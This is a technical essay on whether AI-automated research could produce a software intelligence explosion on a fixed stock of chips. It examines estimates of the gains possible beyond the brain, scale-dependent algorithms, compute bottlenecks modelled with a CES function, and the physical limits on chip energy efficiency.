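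Today's AI models already have plenty of data for their size, so they can't gain 4.5 OOMs by fixing a data shortage. They would first need an algorithm that learns as well as the brain does from little data and then keeps improving with more. If AI is 4 OOMs less efficient than a person even though the person has too little data, then its learning algorithm is about 8.5 OOMs worse than the brain's. The total room for improvement stays the same, but more of it has to come from better algorithms, and less from better data, than the list of seven factors suggests.

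Further progress would also require new training data. One reader of the paper objected that much recent progress came from training larger models on existing text, and that no number of AI researchers could find another body of text as large as the internet. Davidson agreed that the treatment of data is one of the model's biggest weaknesses. AI systems would have to create the data, for instance by building virtual environments or by carrying out tasks and recording the results. But internet text is poorly suited to teaching real-world tasks, so data made for those tasks could teach much more per token.

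### More ability from the same computation, or the same ability from less

A company can use an efficiency gain to train an equally able system with less computation, or a more able one with the same amount. Davidson and Houlden call these directions "downwards" and "upwards", and their estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs is for upwards gains.

The downward limit could be much closer. Ten OOMs below a human upbringing is 10¹⁴ FLOP, or one operation for each synapse in the brain. Nobody expects to train an expert researcher with that. Ten OOMs upwards would mean that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a system as able as one that learned the way people do with 10³⁴ FLOP. No such learner exists, which makes this claim harder to rule out and harder to test.

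The calculation for the brain's shortage of data shows that the two directions can give different answers. Its 4.5 OOMs is a downward gain, since it compares two learners with the same error. To measure the upward gain, we would use the brain's 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model at 20 tokens per parameter. The model would have about 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the same as Chinchilla, and the avoidable error would fall from 1.13 to 0.23. A network the size of the brain would need about 300 times a person's data to do as well, or 9,000 years of experience, so the upward gain is only 2.5 OOMs. If the network also had to grow to keep the brain's ratio of parameters to data, the gain would be 4.9 OOMs.

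The gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between AI and people is downward, because it compares the computation needed for the same ability. Davidson and Houlden add upward gains to it to get their total, which is valid only if an OOM is worth the same in both directions.

Past gains offer little help in estimating the upward limit. As a reason for scepticism, Davidson and Houlden note that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 2 OOMs in three years, and that Epoch AI found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the online discussion that these are downward gains, which Davidson and Houlden expect to be smaller than upward ones. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument and knew of no data on upward gains. One could get such data by training the best possible model today with GPT-2's computation, then using 2019 scaling trends to estimate how much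 computation an equally good model would have needed then.

### If early childhood leaves little to improve

One reader of the March essay thought 13 OOMs was implausible because children spend much of their first years building a basic model of the world, and evolution has had a very long time to perfect how they do it. The reader argued that better schooling would not shorten this stage, and cited the similarities between humans and chimpanzees described by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich as a sign that learning in the first year or two is close to an evolutionary optimum.

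This could be a severe limit on downward gains. If two years out of 30 can't be shortened, the computation needed to train to the same ability can fall by at most a factor of 15 (1.2 OOMs), even if everything after the age of two takes none. But it hardly limits upward gains, because those two years use only 7% of the computation and the other 93% could go to much better learning.

One reply in defence of the essay was that the objection did not address the shortage of data relative to the brain's size. It also raised the question of whether learning after the age of five or six could still become many times more efficient. The reader who had objected thought that learning at around age ten was presumably far from optimal. Another reader doubted the comparison with chimpanzees because it set the best chimpanzees against fairly average humans. The best that evolution can do with a brain may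 also differ from the best that anyone can do with a computer. A toddler's way of learning may be ideal for slow cells that adjust only to their neighbours, and software could still improve on it a lot.

### Gains that grow with the size of the problem

The estimate treats each improvement as a fixed factor, but the gains from some of the best improvements in algorithms grow with the size of the problem. Suppose an old method takes n² steps for a problem with n parts, and a new one takes n steps. The new method is a thousand times faster (3 OOMs) on a problem with a thousand parts, and a million times faster (6 OOMs) on one with a million parts. One reader argued that any single number for such a gain has to be an average over the problems people solve, and those will change as AI takes on larger ones. The reader thought this could matter most for algorithms that search for better network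 designs or training methods.

Software still has a limit, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. But the distance to that limit depends on the task, so a figure such as 10 OOMs is incomplete without a type and size of problem. Davidson and Houlden give only a general task, AI research.

### Does the range have any evidence behind it?

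Another reader asked why a better learning rule should be worth 3 to 30 times, and not 300 or 3 million. The known physical limits on computation barely constrain this number, or the 300 at the top of the range for better data. Finnveden similarly thought a total of 14 OOMs was not so extreme for the limits of what any technology could do, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas this estimate starts from the brain.

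Davidson mostly accepted the reviewers' criticisms of individual factors. He added the factor for a better learning rule after a reviewer said that there could be further fundamental gains. This factor was in effect an allowance for every other possible improvement, and leaving it out would have biased the total downwards. He also added a warning that this factor and the one for physical constraints could plausibly be larger than his upper guesses.

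Davidson and the reader still disagreed about whether any evidence supports the range. The reader saw none, and worried that the paper's equations and simulations would make people think there was some. Davidson replied that anyone can see roughly where some of the numbers come from, and that the people who guessed the rest found several big improvements beyond the brain when they might have found none. Davidson granted that this would not change the mind of someone who already believed that one of the factors was enormous.

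Both are partly right. Three of the factors have at least a rough calculation behind them: more data, more relevant data, and human variation. Together they come to between 2 and 7 OOMs. The other four have none, and they also come to between 2 and 7. So about half of the range is guesswork, and the calculation for more data, which is most of the other half, depends on a rule that may not apply to brains. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions:

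| Assumption | Beyond the brain (OOMs) | Total with a gap of 2 to 6 (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Published range | 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 |
| All seven factors, without lowering the top | 4 to 14 | 6 to 20 |
| The same, with 2 more OOMs at the top | 4 to 16 | 6 to 22 |
| No gain from more data | 3 to 9 | 5 to 15 |
| Only the factors with a calculation | 2 to 7 | 4 to 13 |

Across these rows, the low end of the total varies by only 2 OOMs and the high end by 9. Davidson tried the third row after Finnveden's comments, adding the 2 OOMs in case some of the upper guesses were too low. Davidson called the change reasonable, though 16 OOMs still seemed too high. Davidson also found that the change raised the chance of the most extreme explosions by roughly ten percentage points.

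## Checking how much of the software gain is reachable without more chips

The range of 6 to 16 OOMs describes how much better software could become in principle. A company with a fixed stock of chips might not get that far, because some algorithms help only in training runs too large for its chips to run, and some ideas need experiments that it doesn't have enough chips for.

### Algorithms that work better in larger training runs

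An algorithm is scale-dependent if its advantage over the one it replaces grows with the amount of training computation. Suppose a new method is ten times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its advantage doubles each time the run gets ten times larger. In a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 640 times as efficient. Anyone comparing the two runs would see a lot of software progress, even though nobody invented anything between them. If the stock of chips had been fixed, the advantage would have stayed at about tenfold.

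*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is the most direct attempt to find out how much past progress was of this kind. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of this gain, starting with ablations, in which researchers swap one component of a model for an older version and measure how much more computation the model then needs to reach the same prediction error.

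The experiments used a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. Most components made little difference. A better way of encoding each word's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gives a modern Transformer 21.7 times the efficiency of the older type of network (1.3 OOMs), but the real figure was 7.9 times (0.9 OOMs). Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of gains beyond the brain multiplies seven guesses and could be too high for a similar reason.

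In the second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of scale. They compared Transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the usual design for language models before 2017. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, then fitted a curve to each family. Extra computation helped the Transformers more. The Transformers needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTMs to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error. Extending the curves to the size of notable training runs in 2017 gives a factor of 77.

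The gain from changing how companies divide computation between network size and data also turned out to depend on scale. An influential rule from 2020 put most extra computation into larger networks, while the Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases size and data in equal proportion. The older rule requires more computation, by a factor that grows with scale and had reached 3.7 by 2023.

In the projection, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352 at 2023 scale. Combined with the other scale-dependent change, the gain is about 1,300. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted contributes a factor of only 2.6, which brings the total to 3,360, or 3.5 OOMs. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total in OOMs.

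*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a smaller study with similar results. Combining three improvements that work at any scale made a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient. Changes that need a lot of computation, mainly the Transformer and its offshoots, can deliver 10- to 50-fold gains or more. Josephson's team relied partly on the literature to decide which improvements were scale-dependent, and did not test each one at several scales.

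### The same years with computation held constant

The 2025 version of the paper also projected progress from 2017 to 2025, and found a 21,400-fold gain if training runs grew as they did in reality. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, the gain is only 155-fold if every training run stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP:

| | Training runs grow | Training runs stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP |
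|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 21,400 | 155 |
| Gain in OOMs | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Time for efficiency to double | about 7 months | about 13 months |

About half of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude, disappears when computation is held constant. Nearly all of the rest comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

The discussion section of the paper's 2025 version puts progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP at only about 20-fold. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own experiments, where the Transformer was already 26 times as efficient as the LSTM in smaller runs. The abstract of the version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, omits the 21,400-fold figure and instead gives 6,930-fold progress by 2023, which was also in the 2025 text. The revised text lowers this to 3,360-fold. Scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain in the revised projection to 2023, close to their 91%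 share in the projection to 2025.

The main weakness is that the projection extends far beyond the data. Epoch AI's article on software progress notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the projection goes up to 10²³. Hardly anyone has tried to tune LSTMs for large training runs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap.

They may also have underestimated scale-dependence, because they counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. Within each study, the gain grew with computation.

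None of this directly lowers the range of 6 to 16 OOMs, but it changes how long that much progress should take. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, it would take 6 to 16 years. If half that rate came from growing training runs, it would take 12 to 32 years on a fixed stock of chips, before allowing for any speed-up from AI researchers.

### Why the estimate could go down or up

Forethought argues that scale-dependence could either lower or raise a forecast of software progress on fixed chips. It could lower the forecast because past progress at constant computation was slower than people thought, and future progress may be similarly slow.

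The case for raising it is that the past becomes a worse guide as scale increases. Each increase makes a new set of algorithms worth using, and researchers can't search that set properly until they have enough computation. Small training runs from 2017 are weak evidence of how many good algorithms can be found at 10²⁷ FLOP. If companies scaled up to 10³² FLOP before an intelligence explosion began, AI researchers might then find many algorithms that are out of reach today.

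Larger runs also make good algorithms easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale.

The argument for a higher estimate applies mostly to the beginning of an explosion. A new set of algorithms would give AI researchers plenty to find at first, but no further set would become available while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The size of any new set is also unclear. Under these conditions, I. J. Good's feedback loop could start quickly but stall well before software reached its limit.

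Most of the evidence on scale-dependence is about pretraining, but much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. A model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and Forethought cites several studies in which small models plateaued much earlier than large ones. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too, but knows of no conclusive evidence.

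### Better data as another source of progress

Some of the progress may not have come from algorithms. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, do not have very different designs. Yet if efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Better data could explain much of that gain. Companies have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by AI for the tasks that models need to learn, and they spend billions of dollars a year on it. In Patel and Han's experiments, data improvements contributed a factor more than three times as large as model improvements did, which supports this explanation.

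A company can improve its data without enlarging its training runs, which makes a software explosion more plausible. Epoch AI's author suggests that AI might even drive an explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments.

But good data can take a lot of computation to make. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability and took only 3% as much computation to train. That 33-fold reduction leaves out the computation that went into BERT. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to train both models, which would take 103% of the computation needed for BERT alone.

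The benefit of better data may also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out poor text helps in small training runs, but that with enough computation it is best not to filter. If this holds for other improvements to data, gains measured on small models will overstate the gains in the largest ones.

### How a shortage of experiments could cap research

AI researchers still have to find the algorithms that would work well on the existing chips. They usually test ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many models they can train in a given time. If the chips can perform 10²⁸ FLOP in four months, the company can run at most 100 experiments of 10²⁶ FLOP each, however many researchers it has.

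Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses this problem with a formula that economists use for combining labour and capital, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computation available for research, and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. All three start at 1, today's level. The weight α, which is 0.5 here, sets how much computation matters relative to labour, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of computation if ρ is zero or above, but not if it is negative.

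Take ρ = −0.4 and keep K at 1. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/−0.4), which is about 5.7. Unlimited labour would make research less than six times as fast as today. The table compares this with two higher values of ρ:

| Research labour compared with today | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
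| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited |

These ceilings limit the speed of research, not the total improvement. Research at six times today's speed could still reach the limits of software eventually. But if ideas also get harder to find, progress slows once research stops speeding up.

### Erdil and Barnett's objection

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known version of this argument in a 2025 post for Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes. They cited an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They wrote that a software explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency" at that value. They said they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself, so their figure shows what would happen if AI research were like manufacturing.

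Forethought's author wasn't sure how they got from the formula to this total, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. As software improves, the same chips can run more AI researchers, so labour grows in step with software. Suppose each 3% gain in software makes new ideas harder to find, so that research effort must rise by 1% to keep up the pace. At ρ = −0.4, a 3% increase in labour initially raises effort by 1.5%, so progress accelerates. Once labour and software have each grown 5.7-fold, or 0.75 OOMs, a 3% increase in labour raises effort by only 1%, and progress stops accelerating.

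At ρ = −0.2, acceleration would last until software had improved 32-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. The result also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is the subject of research on returns to software R&D.

This calculation assumes that AI starts out doing about as much research as people do today. Davidson and Houlden's ASARA would do much more. If it counts as 900 times the labour, then at ρ = −0.4 research would jump to 4.8 times today's speed. Later software gains could raise that speed by less than a fifth in total, so a slowdown would follow the jump.

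Erdil still thinks an explosion is unlikely in the next few years. In a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo's probability was above 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) also reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These forecasts don't include an estimate of how many OOMs software could add on fixed chips, so the earlier figure is neither confirmed nor withdrawn.

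### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computation in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more computation per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other, but if they keep the ratio about the same, they probably need both.

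The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily labor can replace computation. If it is above 1, a fixed supply of computation puts no ceiling on the speed of software progress. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, so a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation went with a 2.6% rise in computation per employee. On this estimate, computation would not stop a software explosion.

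The second estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ in their second input. The first uses raw computation, and the second uses the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though chips became cheaper.

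If the second estimate is right, an explosion with a fixed supply of chips requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

The second estimate has a serious data flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the result "badly wrong". The first estimate relies on the same assumption, though less heavily, and both use rough figures for wages and staff.

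So the study can't establish whether there is a ceiling, but it shows that the answer depends on whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models or can learn enough from smaller ones.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Forethought published its note a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, but it already addresses the argument about near-frontier experiments. Forethought first replies that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computation to train, a company can train twice as many on the same chips. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of AI researchers.

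A sceptic can answer that the largest models also become more capable, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Forethought replies that researchers may not need those experiments, because they can extrapolate from smaller ones. It also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, but algorithms kept improving.

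Josephson objects that "small" experiments have become much larger. A test on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small next to GPT-4's training run, but it uses far more computation than most researchers had a few years ago. Tests of this size may be enough to show which algorithms work at scale.

This is a good objection when the stock of chips is fixed. Over the past ten years, research succeeded while experiments shrank relative to the largest models, but the experiments were still growing in absolute terms. With a fixed stock, a company can make its experiments larger only by running fewer of them.

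Scale-dependent algorithms make the problem worse, because small experiments tend to miss them. When researchers introduced multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so its value wasn't obvious. It later became common in large models. Small experiments also produce false positives. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the training of GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

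A single improvement in extrapolation would help, but it wouldn't be enough. If AI could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size, a company could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note that this would move the bottleneck without changing whether an explosion can happen. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the explosion went on.

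Forethought also questions the estimates of ρ. Economists usually estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. The data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If so, the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4 looks too low, since far smarter and faster researchers should speed up progress even more.

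The note estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. A value in that range would leave the early part of an explosion mostly unaffected but could slow it after a few OOMs. The note gives a 10–40% chance that software improves by at least 5 OOMs in under a year without new hardware. Erdil and Barnett's figure and the note's both allow for a computation bottleneck and differ mainly in how early it would matter.

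### Measured rates of software progress

Faster progress in recent years might seem to show that there is no ceiling nearby. Epoch AI collected estimates of how quickly software reduces the training computation needed for a given ability. They include two studies by Ho and colleagues, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table adds the two rates implied by Gundlach and colleagues' projections for 2017 to 2025:

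| Estimate | Gain per year | OOMs per year | Reported range of gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 0.5 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 0.8 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | 20-fold | 1.3 | 2 to 200 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3-fold | 0.5 | 2 to 40 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing training runs | 3.5-fold | 0.5 | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, constant at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 0.3 | not given |

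The ranges are wide because few models have known training computation, and small differences between them can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. A year at that rate would give a 244-million-fold gain. Some methods also treat all companies as having equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce one of the estimated rates of progress by up to a factor of nine.

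Only the last row holds computation constant, and it is a projection. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, allow a more direct comparison because they used the same amount of training computation. The newer model does much better on a standard test of general knowledge, and Epoch AI converts that improvement into a gain of two- to fivefold a year, or 0.3 to 0.7 OOMs. The gain includes better data as well as better algorithms. The comparison still doesn't test how fast software improves with a fixed supply of chips, because OpenAI had far more computation for experiments in 2025 than in 2020 and could use larger models to produce training data.

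### What the acceleration of 2026 says about a ceiling

The newest evidence is that OpenAI's prediction error has fallen faster since February 2026. Cotra and Denain measured it in log-perplexity, which fell by 0.022 a year before that month and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model assigns to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

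This is evidence against the idea that pretraining has already stopped producing gains. But OpenAI was adding chips throughout, so the data don't show how much of the improvement would have happened without them. We also can't tell from the data whether the change of pace will last or is the one-time catch-up that gw suspects.

Prediction error also doesn't reflect a large part of software progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same error after pretraining. On a scale of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. If pretraining reached a ceiling, software could still improve in ways that prediction error doesn't measure.

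Progress on broader measures of ability has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer doubts that AI's help with research caused the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, and AI agents were not yet good enough in 2024 to be the cause. The cause may instead be that each company adopted reasoning training, at different times. A one-time gain like this would show that large improvements were still available, but not that AI can keep finding them.

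Even clear evidence that AI was speeding up research would be of little help in estimating the ceiling. In the CES example, ten times as much research labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0. Errors in measuring software progress are much larger than that difference. The two cases become easy to distinguish only when AI supplies hundreds or thousands of times as much research labour as people do now. At a thousand times, progress is 4.9 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0.

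## Estimating how much better present chip technology can become

The software estimates assume that chips don't improve. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve by about 2 OOMs within present technology. They base this on *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which calculates the least energy a chip could use for one operation. CMOS is the kind of transistor circuit found in nearly all of today's chips.

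### Why operations per joule is the unit

The speed of a data centre is the efficiency of its chips multiplied by its power supply:

FLOP per second = FLOP per joule × joules per second

If its power supply stays the same, a data centre can do more computing per second only by getting more operations out of each joule (FLOP/J). For example, Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its newest chips, called Rubin, can train models at up to 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. A watt is a joule per second, so the whole site gets up to 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. Raising that efficiency tenfold would make the site ten times as fast on the same power.

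Using FLOP/J also keeps two of the feedback loops separate. Davidson and colleagues measure growth in chip production by the energy that AI chips use. Multiplying that energy by FLOP/J gives total computing without counting any gain twice.

### Chips that get cheaper or faster without getting more efficient

One reader of the March essay objected that some improvements in chips don't raise FLOP/J. A lower price is one example. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on H100s bought 25% more performance at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, after inflation, although the chip's specifications hadn't changed. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Across all AI chips, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year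 since 2023.

One of the essay's authors agreed, but said they had wanted a clean figure for each factor and still believed their total for chip technology and chip production was right. Cheaper chips let a company buy more, but the extra chips need extra power, so the gain appears in the estimate for chip production.

This is a good reply for a long-run limit, because price cuts alone can add only about 1 OOM. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chip were free, computing would become 11 times cheaper, and any further fall in cost would require better efficiency or cheaper electricity. Over a few years, though, a company may run short of money before it runs short of power, and then price matters more.

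A chip can also become faster by using more power. Nvidia raised Rubin's power from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, according to an unofficial source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. This is 28% more power, so the chip's FLOP/J fell unless it became at least 28% faster.

FLOP/J also leaves out some gains in running finished models. Chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips, so faster connections can increase the useful work a chip does without increasing its top speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Rubin systems as for the previous generation, though Rubin's 4-bit FLOP/J is only about twice as high. But faster connections can at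 most keep a chip busy all the time, so a training run that already reaches 40% of top speed could gain no more than a factor of 2.5.

### Where the energy goes

Ho and colleagues divide the energy of one operation into two parts, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors switched. In the second part, C is the capacitance of a wire per unit length (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of a wire, and V is the voltage. N appears again because the model assumes each switched transistor charges at least one wire.

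They estimated how far each input could fall:

- **Energy per switch:** Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for storing a bit. Storing it reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times more. Earlier papers put the minimum for a practical switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and Ho and colleagues extended the top of this range to 10⁻¹⁸. Switching a logic gate today takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules.
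- **Number of switches:** A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. Typically only 10% of a chip's transistors switch at a time, which gives a minimum of 30. The maximum of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control circuits, with nearly all of them switching. The H100 seems to have an overhead of about this size.
- **Capacitance:** This has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Better insulation could reduce it by at most a factor of four, and thinner wires would slow the signals down. The range nevertheless allows for a tenfold reduction.
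- **Wire length:** An H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, roughly five times the spacing between transistor gates. An industry roadmap expects this spacing to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would give 190 nanometres of wire. The smallest transistors that physics might allow would need 12.5.
- **Voltage:** Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but the current when it is on would then be only about four times the current when it is off, and correcting the errors would probably cancel out the savings. Some studies find that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, and another argues that practical chips need 0.5. The range is 0.1 to 0.6.

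The model leaves out leakage, which is current that flows even when nothing switches. An H100 built with older transistors would lose about 520 watts to leakage, but modern transistors reduce this to about a hundredth of a watt. Leakage could matter again at very low voltages.

If every input is at the middle of its range, counted in OOMs, the limit is 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. The table shows what happens when one input moves to either end and the others stay in the middle:

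| Input | Range | Limit at the best end (FLOP/J) | Limit at the worst end (FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Switches and wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
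| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The number of switches matters by far the most, because it multiplies both parts of the equation. This number depends less on physics than on how specialised a chip can become. A chip that only multiplied 4-bit numbers would need little control circuitry, but it could run few other programs.

### The simulation and its result

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each input and calculates the energy per operation. Each OOM within a range is equally likely to be sampled. Some inputs may depend on one another in unknown ways, so the simulation also links them at random, which widens the spread of results.

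The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 4-bit precision, with a standard deviation of 0.7 OOMs. This is about half the limit calculated from the middle values. In each draw, whichever of the two parts uses more energy accounts for most of the total, so one bad value lowers the limit more than one good value raises it.

The paper's published range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, is mistaken, because it matches the inputs only if the voltage is not squared. Squaring the voltage gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. A rough recalculation with the voltage squared gives an overall mean of about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, so the simulation itself was probably correct.

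To compare this limit with the H100, whose efficiency they give at 16-bit precision, Ho and colleagues had to convert it. The simplest way of multiplying two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other. That takes 4 × 4 = 16 steps for 4-bit numbers and 16 × 16 = 256 for 16-bit numbers, so they divided the limit by 16:

4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 = 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ such operations a second using 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. The limit is about 207 times higher, or 2.3 OOMs. Davidson and colleagues round this down to 2 OOMs.

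The central estimate is that efficiency can rise about 200-fold. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times, though Ho and colleagues give 50 to 1,000 in their summary of the paper. They put a 50% chance on efficiency ceasing to improve before it reaches the central estimate. The limit would still allow a year-long training run that used as much energy as the whole world did in 2021 to perform about 10³⁵ operations at 16-bit precision, roughly ten billion times as many as GPT-4's training.

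The main reason to think the estimated limit is too high is the energy needed to fetch data from memory. The model uses wire lengths from inside the arithmetic circuits, which Ho and colleagues assume are representative of the whole chip. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip now takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, as much as seven operations on an H100. At the estimated limit, the same energy would power more than 20,000 operations. Unless memory also improved enormously, or chips reused each piece of data far more often, fetching data would use most of the energy long before arithmetic reached its limit.

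### The efficiency of chips in 2026

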